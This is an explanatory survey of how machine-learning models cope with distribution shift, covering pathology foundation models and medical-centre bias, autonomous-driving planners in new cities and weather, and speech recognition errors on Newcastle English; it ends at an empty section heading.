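Foundation models seem to be more sensitive to changes in stain than in scanner. Before fine-tuning, the seven models in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* identified the matching patch among 256 candidates in 56% to 83% of trials when the stain changed, compared with 75% to 98% when only the scanner changed. Some of this gap must arise because the differently stained patches came from neighbouring sections, whose tissue differs slightly.

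The effect on diagnosis is often smaller than one would expect from such numbers. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* examined models that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of bowel cancer. Pale stains, and stains in which the two dyes looked alike, tended to lower performance modestly. But some models showed the opposite effect, so a laboratory can't infer much about one model from results for another. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found that three foundation models performed fairly well with new stains and scanners, especially if the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

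### The robustness index

Researchers can also examine the representation itself before training a diagnostic model on it. They treat each patch's list of numbers as a point in space and look at its nearest neighbours. If tissue type determines which points are close together, the neighbours should show the same tissue as the patch, whichever medical centre they came from. If the stain and scanner dominate, the neighbours will come from the same centre and may show different tissue.

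Each neighbour falls into one of four groups:

| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | SS | SO |
| Other class | OS | OO |

The class is a biological label, such as tumour or normal. The robustness index uses only two of the groups, with counts added up over all patches:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

Suppose the neighbours include 30 of the same class from other centres and 10 of another class from the same centre. The index is then 30 / (30 + 10), or 0.75. An index of 1 means that every counted neighbour matches by class rather than centre, and 0 means the reverse. The formula leaves out SS neighbours because they could be close due to either the tissue or the centre, and OO neighbours because they share neither.

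An index of 0.5 means equal counts of SO and OS neighbours, but randomly placed points don't always score 0.5. With two classes and five centres in equal numbers, a patch has four times as many potential SO neighbours as OS neighbours, so random placement would give 0.8. Scores from datasets with different mixtures of classes and centres are therefore not directly comparable.

An earlier version of the index divided all neighbours of the same class by all neighbours from the same centre:

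earlier index = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS)

With the same 30 and 10 and no SS neighbours, the earlier index is 3. Adding 100 SS neighbours lowers it to 130/110, or 1.18, although the evidence about biology and centre has not changed. The earlier index has no upper limit, and SS neighbours move it towards 1. Both versions give the same result for which influence is stronger, because the earlier index exceeds 1 exactly when the newer one exceeds 0.5.

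### How strongly models encode the medical centre

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the earlier index and applied it to ten public models. They used 2,000 patches of five cancers from five centres, all from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, and counted the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch. Scores ranged from 0.74 for a model called Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for one called Virchow2, the only model above 1.

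The team also trained simple classifiers to predict the centre from the representations. With Phikon-v2, the predicted centre was correct for 99.3% of patches and the predicted cancer for 83%. Predicting the cancer is harder because a patch may contain no tissue typical of it, while the centre's stain colours the whole patch. The models that were best at predicting the cancer also tended to be best at predicting the centre, so the team asked whether they partly inferred one from the other. This was possible to some extent because two of the centres supplied only three of the five cancers.

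This work grew into a public benchmark called PathoROB. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues first described it in a 2025 preprint, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, and *Nature Communications* published the final version in June 2026. The benchmark covers 20 models and combines four datasets with about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The researchers balanced classes and centres so that the centre alone would not reveal the class. Besides the index, they tested predictions for patches and whole slides, searches for similar cases, and the automatic grouping of images.

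All 20 models had robustness deficits. A simple classifier could use their representations to identify the centre a slide came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that co-led the study. In the preprint, the newer index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. The fine-tuning study later obtained similar scores for seven models, from 0.470 for Phikon-v2 to 0.861 for Virchow2, averaged over three of the PathoROB datasets. Larger models with more varied training data did best, as did models trained on both images and text.

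### Errors from the same centre

De Jong and colleagues looked for a direct link between centres and mistakes, because a high score for predicting the centre doesn't prove that the centre causes mistakes. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common class among its neighbours. For each wrong answer, they checked which centres the neighbours with the wrong class came from. They used only breast and colon tissue because all five centres supplied both. If the centre had no influence, about one in five of these misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch.

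The share was higher for every model. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases. For example, the model might place a patch of breast tissue next to colon tissue from the same laboratory, and the classifier would then mislabel the breast patch as colon.

A trained classifier could in principle avoid this by giving no weight to the numbers that reflect the centre. De Jong and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour errors with those of logistic regression, which learns such weights. Logistic regression failed more often on patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier had got wrong because of their centre. This suggests that training didn't fully remove the centre's influence, although some of those patches may have been hard for any method to classify.

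### Patches hidden by the average

The index summarises a whole dataset in one number, but patches with no SO or OS neighbours don't affect it. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) recalculated the index for 20 models on Camelyon, one of the PathoROB datasets, which contains lymph-node tissue with and without breast cancer. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of patches had any such neighbours among their 11 nearest, so the models' scores were based on different subsets of the data.

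The team proposed a margin that gives every patch its own score. For each patch, it finds the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are, and takes the average distance to each group:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If the SO neighbours are on average 0.2 away and the OS neighbours 0.3 away, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A positive margin means tissue of the same class from another centre lies closer than tissue of another class from the same centre. The table shows results on Camelyon for five of the pathology models and for DINOv2-B, a network trained on everyday photographs. The two accuracy columns are for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

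| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, centre | Robustness index | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
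| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

For every pathology model, the worst tenth of patches in each of three datasets had a negative average margin, meaning that the centre mattered more than the tissue on average. A hospital might want to know whether those patches share a tumour type or a laboratory, which the index can't show. However, the margin needs centre labels and can't be used to detect a nuisance factor that nobody has recorded.

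The network trained on photographs had a higher robustness index than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it was the worst at distinguishing tumour from normal tissue. As with the Stockholm slides, a model can appear robust partly because it captures less detail of any kind.

Phikon-v2 has an index near zero on Camelyon, yet the nearest-neighbour classifier is 95% accurate using its features. This is possible because most of a patch's closest neighbours are SS, meaning they come from the same centre and show the same class. They vote for the right answer, but the index doesn't count them. High accuracy at familiar centres can therefore depend on SS neighbours, which a patch from a new hospital with no labelled slides wouldn't have.

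The margin adds little to the ranking of models. Its rankings on Camelyon had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the index, and ranking models by how well a classifier can predict the centre gave nearly the same order. Rankings were also similar across the three datasets, with exceptions such as Midnight-12k, which came seventh on Camelyon and first on the other two.

### Differences within one laboratory

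Comparing medical centres misses variation between slides from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) used prostate biopsies from nine patients, one per patient, all from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Seven foundation models produced representations of 2,770 patches. A nearest-neighbour classifier used these to sort the patches into benign tissue and Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal a tumour's glands look. The distinction between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether doctors treat a patient or only monitor the cancer.

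Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% when the classifier was trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth. A separate classifier identified which of the nine slides a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. It still did well after the researchers removed all colour from the images, so correcting the stain colour would not be enough to hide a slide's identity.

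The drop in accuracy between slides has several possible causes. Each slide comes from a different patient, so its "signature" reflects the patient's biology as well as the slide's thickness, stain and focus. The mix of patterns also varies, which is a prevalence shift: pattern 4 makes up 74% of the patches on one slide and 15% on another. Based on the slide counts, a classifier that always answered "pattern 4" would average about 46% accuracy, and most of the models did little better than that on a new slide. Nine slides are too few to rank the models with confidence.

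In the benchmark, representations that held less information about the source didn't always lead to better diagnoses. Virchow2 had the smallest share of neighbours from the same slide but tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on new slides, although its representations also made the slide easiest to identify. It used larger patches than the other models, which may have helped in predicting both the diagnosis and the slide.

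The results also show why developers should keep all of a patient's slides in either the training set or the test set. Ebbert and Della Corte cite an earlier finding that putting patches from the same patient in both sets can inflate performance estimates by up to 41%.

### When traces of the centre cause misdiagnosis

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, t for signs of a tumour and c for the centre, and a diagnostic model computes the score

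score = a·t + b·c

If tumours make up the same share of every centre's training data, c carries no information about the diagnosis, and training does not push b away from zero. The centre can still be identified from c, but this does no harm. If one centre supplies all the tumours and another all the normal tissue, c predicts the label perfectly and b can become large. The model will then misjudge a tumour from the "normal" centre. In one PathoROB example, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

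Grisi and colleagues tested this mechanism by training simple classifiers on data in which the centre predicted the class more and more strongly. Models whose representations grouped patches by centre lost more accuracy. At centres included in the training data, the rank correlation between the median margin and the remaining accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93, and the robustness index correlated about as strongly. At new centres, the correlation for the margin was 0.64 to 0.85. A weaker correlation is to be expected there, because new centres differ in other ways besides losing the association between centre and class.

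Balancing the training data is not always enough, because the centre can also change t. For instance, nuclei measure larger in thicker sections, and no choice of b fully corrects for that if the model can't separate the effect of thickness from that of disease. The Stockholm classifiers showed this kind of harm when their probabilities changed with the scanner.

De Jong and colleagues doubt that developers can remove the centre's influence afterwards without bias. Patients differ between centres, so the numbers that encode the centre probably also encode some biology, and deleting them could discard useful information. Others have argued that foundation models should capture every visible difference and that the diagnostic model should ignore the irrelevant ones.

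Diagnostic models may be able to partly ignore differences between hospitals. In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) tested eight foundation models on 621 skin-tumour slides from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. Accuracy tended to be lower when a model's representations separated the hospitals more clearly. This separation explained 43% of the variation in accuracy for a classifier that only compared each slide with the average of each class, and 35% for one that learned which patches and features to use. With GPFM, the learned classifier reached 81% accuracy and the simple one 62%. Eight models are too few to make the difference between 43% and 35% convincing. The least accurate model, PLIP, also separated the hospitals most strongly, so it may account for much of the trend.

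*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) offers stronger evidence, from 27,042 slides of 6,155 patients. The researchers trained thousands of diagnostic models on representations from eight foundation models, adding a penalty for sensitivity to technical differences. The predictions became more robust and more accurate, even though the representations still contained traces of the scanner.

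## Driving in new weather, light and cities

Some differences between cities are nuisance factors that a driving model should ignore, but others change how the car should drive, so a model that ignored all of them would be dangerous. A diagnosis, by contrast, should not depend on which laboratory stained the slide.

### What should change the driving decision

| What differs | Examples | Effect on the correct decision |
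|---|---|---|
| What the sensors receive | Night, glare, rain on the lens, a different camera | Usually none, if the road and traffic are the same |
| What the road looks like | Paint, sign design, lane layout | None for style, but layout and meaning matter |
| How people behave | Side of the road, priority rules, number of pedestrians | Usually large |

Snow whitens the image, which is a nuisance, and hides lane markings, which removes information. It also makes the road slippery, which increases the braking distance. This distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h a car needs about 14 metres on dry asphalt (μ = 0.7) and 49 metres on packed snow (μ = 0.2). The part of the model that chooses the speed should therefore respond to snow, even though the part that locates other cars should be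 invariant to it.

Road markings are a mixed case too. A yellow line separates opposing traffic in the United States, while in Germany yellow paint marks temporary lanes at roadworks. *CityGen* (2026) describes a way to adapt to a new city's appearance without labelled data, by generating training images from a detailed road map and giving them the city's visual style. A model can learn what the streets look like from such images, but not how local people drive.

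Differences in behaviour often change p(y | x), the relation between the input and the correct answer. Given the same view of an empty two-way street, a car should use the right-hand lane in Boston and the left-hand lane in Singapore. Invariance can't help here, because the model's output has to change with the local traffic rules.

### Changing one condition at a time

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) described driving conditions by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). They trained networks to drive from camera images in one combination of these factors, usually dry summer days in the countryside with other cars on the road. They then tested the networks in combinations that differed from the training conditions in one, two or three factors.

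The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that re-renders recordings of real drives to match the car's new position. This is closed-loop testing, in which each action affects what the network sees next. A run succeeded if the car completed 200 steps, just under seven seconds of driving, without a failure such as leaving the road.

The table gives the percentage of successful runs. The convolutional network and the plain vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate, learned only from the driving data. The other three policies combined a small transformer with features from an unchanged foundation model.

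| Policy | All new conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 57.2 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 17 ms |
| Transformer with DINO | 84.0 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | about 40 ms |
| Transformer with CLIP | 86.4 | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | about 67 ms |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 2,355 ms |

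The convolutional network and the plain transformer both succeeded in every run under their training conditions, so the first change in conditions caused most of their drop in success. A simpler, fully connected network averaged 36.9% success in new conditions. Foundation-model features helped greatly, but the most accurate policy was too slow for real driving, since a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in the time BLIP-2 takes to make one decision. Giving the plain transformer 16 consecutive frames instead of one lowered its average to 49.2%.

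Moving from the countryside to the city and from day to night each reduced success by about 31%, averaged over the models. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and rain reduced it by 7%. Going from summer to autumn reduced success by 10%, but going from autumn to spring reduced it by 85%. The only autumn-trained model in the main results had learned from a single recorded drive, so the 85% drop may reflect scarce training data more than the season.

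The loss from combined changes was not the sum of the separate losses. City and night together lowered performance by 29%, slightly less than either did alone, while going from spring to summer and from day to night lowered it by 81%. These averages cover different sets of models, but a similar effect appeared within one model. The BLIP-2 policy trained on rural summer days succeeded in 60.6% of runs in the city by day and 84.8% in the city at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that urban lighting makes important edges visible again. However, the simulator replays particular drives, so the daytime route may have been harder.

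The researchers trained the plain transformer separately on five drives from each of three seasons. Summer gave the best average in new conditions (52.4%), followed by snowy winter (50.9%) and spring (45.4%). When only one factor changed, the winter model succeeded in 98% of runs and the summer model in 65%. The 98% is weak evidence that training in snow prepares a model for night or for cities, because only one condition in the study's main results table differs from the winter training data in a single factor, and that condition replaces cars with animals.

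More data from the same conditions helped modestly. Training on 14 summer drives instead of five raised the average from 52.4% to 57.2%. The paper's headline gain of 11.8 points compares 14 summer drives with five spring drives, so it also reflects the change of season. More varied training data helped in some conditions. Adding summer nights to the BLIP-2 policy's training data raised success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, while success in the original condition fell only from 100% to 98.3%.

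### From Boston to Singapore and back

Moving to another city can change the sensor input, the road and people's behaviour at once. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained planners in one city and tested them in others without further training. An end-to-end planner takes in sensor data and outputs the car's path for the next few seconds. One set of tests used nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Its training portions were small, with 2.1 hours from Boston and 1.7 from Singapore.

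The nuScenes tests were open-loop, meaning the planner proposed a path but never controlled the car. The main measure of error was the distance between the proposed path and the human driver's path, averaged over three seconds. A planner whose image network was pretrained on labelled everyday photographs had an error of 0.60 metres when trained and tested in Boston. When the same planner was tested in Singapore, its error was 5.86 metres, almost ten times as large, and the share of proposed paths that would have hit something rose from 0.32% to about 6.2%. For a planner trained in Singapore, the error in Boston was only 1.28 times the error in Singapore.

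SparseDrive, a planner trained only on Boston data, loses less accuracy in Singapore. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that its error rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. Letting the planner adjust itself to incoming images, without labels, removed 10% to 36% of the added error. The tenfold loss therefore depends on the planner and its pretraining as well as on the two cities.

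Naeinian and colleagues then switched the image network to self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by predicting hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Pretraining on nuScenes images with one such method, I-JEPA, reduced the Boston-to-Singapore error ratio from 9.77 to 1.20, and the collision rate was lower in Singapore than in Boston. Using I-JEPA on everyday photographs still left a ratio of 6.12, so the driving images seem to have mattered more than the method. But nuScenes covers both cities, so pretraining on all of it would show the network streets from the test city, though not how people drove there.

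A bad planner can still have a low ratio, because the ratio compares a planner only with itself. One network pretrained on photographs had an error of 2.38 metres in Boston, its training city. I-JEPA doesn't seem to have this problem. After training on both cities, a planner using its nuScenes version had an error of 0.61 metres, compared with 0.69 for the original planner.

The team also used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planners on safety, progress and comfort in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. With an image network trained on labelled photographs, planners trained in Boston did best, averaging 56.8% in the other three cities, and those trained in Singapore did worst, averaging 48.9%. Singapore supplied the least data, 5.8 hours, and is the only one of the four where people drive on the left. Data volume can't explain the whole ranking, because Las Vegas supplied 73 hours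 and Boston only 12. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) similarly finds that variety of places matters more than volume for models that learn to predict driving scenes.

On NAVSIM, self-supervised pretraining on nuScenes raised a camera-only planner's scores by 3% to 4% or slightly more, depending on the training city. A planner that also used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, had smaller and less consistent gains. Each result comes from a single training run. A revised abstract of *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* from June 2026 is more cautious than the original and attributes large reductions in the loss to only "some" of the pretraining methods on nuScenes.

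It is also unclear whether one direction is always harder. Singapore was a good training city for nuScenes but the worst for NAVSIM. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that SparseDrive had a slightly larger error going from Singapore to Boston (1.01 metres) than from Boston to Singapore (0.90 metres).

### Why a mirrored street can be a wrong example

Naeinian and colleagues suspect that the side of the road explains much of the loss in Singapore. If so, one might try to prepare a Boston model by flipping its training images left to right and reversing the steering angle. Write M for the flip, and let positive angles mean steering left. Training on both versions pushes the model f towards the equivariance

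f(Mx) = −f(x)

This is correct for following a bend on an empty one-way road, since the mirror image of a left bend is a right bend. It fails on a two-way street. Suppose a car is in the middle of an unmarked street that looks the same on both sides, so that Mx = x. The equation then becomes f(x) = −f(x), so f(x) = 0 and the car continues down the middle.

The training data lead to the same result. A Boston driver in that position would steer right, say by 4 degrees, so the original label is −4. The flipped copy shows the same image with the label +4. A network that minimises squared error learns their average, 0.

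The flipped example becomes valid if the traffic rules flip as well. Let r be the side of the road on which people drive and r′ the other side. The correct requirement is

f(Mx, r′) = −f(x, r)

When mirrored, a right turn in Boston, close to the kerb and without crossing oncoming traffic, becomes a left turn of the kind drivers make in Singapore. In Boston, the mirrored turn would end in the wrong lane. Even if the model receives the side of the road traffic drives on as an input, mirrored Boston scenes do not fully match Singapore. Lettering on signs is reversed, and turning right on red, which is legal at many Boston junctions, becomes turning left on red, which Singapore allows only where a sign permits it.

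### New streets without new images

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) excluded the effects of sensor changes by giving their planners a map and the positions of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Only the roads and people's behaviour changed. The planners had been developed for nuPlan, a benchmark with data from US cities and Singapore.

The team converted drone recordings into 1,182 test scenarios: 490 from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 101 from Berlin and 180 from San Francisco. Recordings made from a car can miss a pedestrian behind a parked van, who is then missing from the simulation too. Filming from above avoids this problem. In each scenario, the planner controlled one recorded vehicle for 15 seconds while the others repeated their original movements. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a serious safety violation sets the score to 0.

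| Planner | Method | nuPlan | New cities | No at-fault collision | Progress along route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | – | 96.4 | 90.7 | 100% | 99% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89% | 83% |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89% | 50% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 79% | 49% |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 89% | 39% |
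| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86% | 36% |

Imitation planners learn to copy human drivers, while CaRL learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for progress, safety and comfort. Four of the five planners scored within about four points of one another on nuPlan, but their scores differed widely in the new cities. Many of the failures came from excessive caution. PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions as often as CaRL but covered only half of the human's route. People drive on the right in all five test cities, so the side of the road can't explain the losses. Denser crowds of pedestrians and cyclists are a more likely cause, although the benchmark does not separate their effect from that of the new street layouts.

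CaRL may lead partly because its training rewards resemble the benchmark's score. The comparison with nuPlan is also uneven, because the team relaxed several scoring limits after the human drivers in the new recordings received only about 65 points under the standard rules. For example, a car could stray 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3. The planners' true drops in score are therefore probably larger than the table shows.

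Results also depended on the simulated traffic. When the other vehicles reacted to the planner according to simple rules, PLUTO's score rose from 36.7 to 63.0, while CaRL's fell slightly to 70.3. Such traffic may give way too easily. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) describes tests of 14 planners on nuPlan. Nearly all scores fell when learned, more realistic traffic replaced the rule-based kind.

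The "drift" half of the benchmark disturbs the car's steering and acceleration. Independent errors at each step partly cancel out, while errors that persist for about half a second push the car steadily to one side. On nuPlan, strong independent errors reduced the Diffusion Planner's score from 89.9 to 63.4, and persistent ones to 52.9. CaRL stayed above 87 in both tests, probably because learning by trial and error had exposed it to its own mistakes, whereas recordings of competent drivers contain few recoveries from a bad position.

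### Comparing a new scene with familiar ones

RoCA, developed by Qualcomm researchers, is a training method for planners that use camera images. It builds a collection of reference scenes, each paired with a path that a human driver took, and arranges them in 112 groups of similar manoeuvres. For a new scene, it selects a group and predicts a path by giving more influence to the reference scenes that resemble the new one:

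path = w + κ(e, B) κ(B, B)⁻¹ W

Here e is the representation of the new scene, B contains the reference scenes in the group, w is their average path and W holds each path's deviation from that average. The function κ measures similarity, from 1 for identical scenes towards 0 for unrelated ones. This technique, a Gaussian process, also gives an uncertainty, expressed as a variance. With a single reference scene that has similarity k to the new scene, the variance is 1 − k², ignoring a small noise term. It rises from 0.19 for a close match (k = 0.9) to 0.91 for a poor one (k = 0.3).

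RoCA then guides the training of an ordinary planner, which needs no extra computing time on the road. Yasarla and colleagues trained SparseDrive in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

| Training | Data from Singapore | Path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.904 m | 0.174% |
| RoCA | None | 0.791 m | 0.154% |
| RoCA | Images only | 0.711 m | 0.132% |
| Ordinary | Images and human paths | 0.544 m | 0.114% |
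| RoCA | Images and human paths | 0.492 m | 0.096% |

RoCA helped at every stage, but recordings of how people drive in Singapore helped more. A company that can label only a little local data can use RoCA's uncertainty to choose which scenes to label. RoCA's error was 0.673 metres when trained on the most uncertain 5% of the Singapore training data and 0.707 metres when trained on a random 5%.

The study also included tests on artificially degraded images. With motion blur, RoCA reduced SparseDrive's collision rate from 0.369% to 0.208% without adaptation. The low-light test is less convincing because SparseDrive's reported error was smaller on the darkened images (0.58 metres) than on the ordinary ones (0.65 metres).

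Path error is a limited measure of driving. AD-MLP, a planner that receives the car's motion but no camera images, had almost the same error as SparseDrive on ordinary nuScenes data, about 0.66 metres. But on scenes that required a turn, its collision rate was 1.40%, against 0.31% for SparseDrive. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yasarla and colleagues added a closed-loop test in simulation, in which RoCA raised the driving score of another planner, ORION, from 77.7 to 80.4. They also moved ORION from simulated to real images, where RoCA reduced its path error from 0.98 to 0.68 metres before any adaptation.

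### Robotaxis in new cities and winter weather

Robotaxi companies can avoid some shifts by choosing where and when to drive. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes how the US company Waymo enters a city. Waymo compares its cars' performance there with an established baseline, identifies local peculiarities and refines the software where necessary. It wrote that these peculiarities were "becoming fewer with every city". By February 2026 it was carrying passengers in ten metropolitan areas, according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026).

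Waymo also reported 11 times fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers. This result describes a whole service in operation, including its sensors, software and decisions about when to suspend rides, so it can't be compared with a score on nuScenes or nuPlan, where researchers choose the conditions and the planner can't decline to drive. The large losses of research planners trained on a few hours of data also don't predict how a commercial fleet will perform.

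London has left-hand traffic and, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026), a medieval street layout full of cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians. Uber and the British company Wayve opened a robotaxi service there in September 2026. Drivers remained on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*), so the launch does not show that the system can drive there unsupervised.

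Waymo took longer to prepare for snow than for most new cities. In July 2025 the company said it had not yet validated driverless operation in snow (The Denver Gazette, 2025). In October, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) described tens of thousands of miles of driving in snowy conditions, along with tests on closed courses and in simulation. Waymo's software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road, and the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Heating and cleaning systems keep the sensors clear.

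Collecting real winter data depends on the weather, and Denver had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century after Waymo started driving there in September 2025, according to Westword. Denver was among four cities in an expansion that Waymo announced in July 2026, though Quartz reported no date for opening to the general public. Waymo also began preparing for service in Minneapolis in November 2025. Waymo's *From the road* (2025) mentions earlier tests in heavier snow in Michigan, California and New York. Minnesota's law on autonomous vehicles was unsettled, and a spokesperson for the state's transport department told the Star Tribune that the department had met Waymo but had no formal relationship with it, and expected legislators to act on the issue in their next session.

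Rain and roadworks still caused trouble in cities that Waymo knew well. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that the company paused its service there on 18 November 2026 after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Two days later, Anderson (2026), in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.*, reported that Waymo had suspended freeway driving nationwide because its cars struggled with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo stopped rides across the Bay Area again from 23 November, this time before the storms arrived. Lund (2026), in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, cites forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. Pausing service protects passengers, but it leaves little evidence in the fleet's safety record about how the cars perform in the weather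 they avoided.

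## Speech recognition across accents and recording conditions

A speech recogniser on a telephone line has to serve whoever calls, from wherever they are, whereas a robotaxi company can choose its cities and suspend service in a storm. For a system that transcribes speech, the speaker's pronunciation and the echo of the room are both nuisance factors. But regional speech also has its own words and grammar, which are part of the content. A good recogniser should ignore how a Newcastle speaker pronounces "like" but keep "nowt", the local word for "nothing".

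### From sound to text

A recogniser typically receives 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. Software divides them into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds and calculates how much energy each window contains at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A vowel appears as a few bands of strong energy, whose positions depend on the shape of the mouth. A "t" appears as a brief silence followed by a burst.

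A neural network called the encoder turns the spectrogram into representations, and a decoder turns those into words or parts of words. If x is the sound and y₁, y₂, y₃ are successive pieces of text, many decoders compute

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

Each piece therefore depends on both the sound and the text so far. Some decoders are large language models that were trained on written text before any speech. According to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), they give the lowest average word error rate (WER) in English when combined with a Conformer, an encoder that processes both short stretches of sound and the whole utterance. Simpler decoders that rely more on the sound are much faster.

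An accent can mislead the encoder when a word's vowel differs from the one in the training data. The preceding text can sometimes correct the mistake. For example, some Newcastle speakers pronounce "sale" much like "seal". Suppose one of them says "sale", and the sound alone favours "seal" by 4 to 1. After "the house is for", the word "sale" might be 200 times as likely as "seal", so the combined odds are 50 to 1 for "sale". After "he showed me the", the two words might be equally likely, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 for "seal". A neural decoder makes the same trade-off between sound and context, though it doesn't calculate the two factors separately.

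Recognisers that rely on context can guess wrongly when the sound is unclear. The University of Zurich describes a 2024 experiment in which Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff compared human listeners with recognisers in adverse conditions. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences but was more likely to fill gaps with entirely wrong information. An older model, wav2vec 2.0, often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions, but readers can at least recognise gibberish as an error.

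### Errors in Newcastle English

Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, traced errors to particular features of a dialect. They ran the commercial recogniser Rev AI, set to UK English, on recordings of spontaneous speech from 83 people in the Newcastle area. Rev AI had done best of four systems in their earlier tests, but its average WER was about 32%. Two trained listeners compared the output with human transcripts and classified 3,005 errors.

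| Type of error | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 60.8% | "like" → "lake", "Saturday" → "Sunday" |
| Local words and place names | 19.6% | Errors on "aye" (yes), "bairn" (child), "Sunderland" |
| Dialect changed to standard English | 9.8% | "me life" → "my life" |
| Grammar | 7.8% | "me own" → "New Orleans" |
| Lost plural ending | 1.3% | "dogs" → "dog" |
| American spelling | 0.7% | "maths" → "math" |

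Vowels caused most of the pronunciation errors. In standard southern English, the tongue moves during the vowel in "say". Many Newcastle speakers hold the vowel steady, and Rev AI repeatedly transcribed their "say" as "see". It also transcribed "see" as "say" 17 times, because the local vowel in "see" differs from the southern one too. A rule that shifted every Newcastle vowel in one direction couldn't correct both errors.

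Consonants also caused errors. Newcastle speakers often produce "p", "t" and "k" partly in the throat, which weakens the burst of sound that identifies them. "Supermarket" was transcribed as "a market" and "compensation" as "conversation".

Serditova and Tang measured 12 speakers' vowels to check that the vowels were causing the errors. A woman with a pronounced glide had one such error, while a man and a woman with short glides towards the centre of the mouth had 15 and 12. The match was imperfect, since two other women had similar glides but one had five errors and the other had one.

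Rhythm may also affect recognition accuracy. Lai and Holliday (2023), cited by Serditova and Tang, found higher error rates for speakers of African American English when their vowel length varied more.

The local word "aye" accounted for 38% of the vocabulary errors. Rev AI also transcribed the verb "gan" (go) as "gun", "gone" or "can". Its developers don't publish its vocabulary or training data, so outsiders can't tell whether such words were missing or just given a low probability.

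### Frequent features and difficult ones

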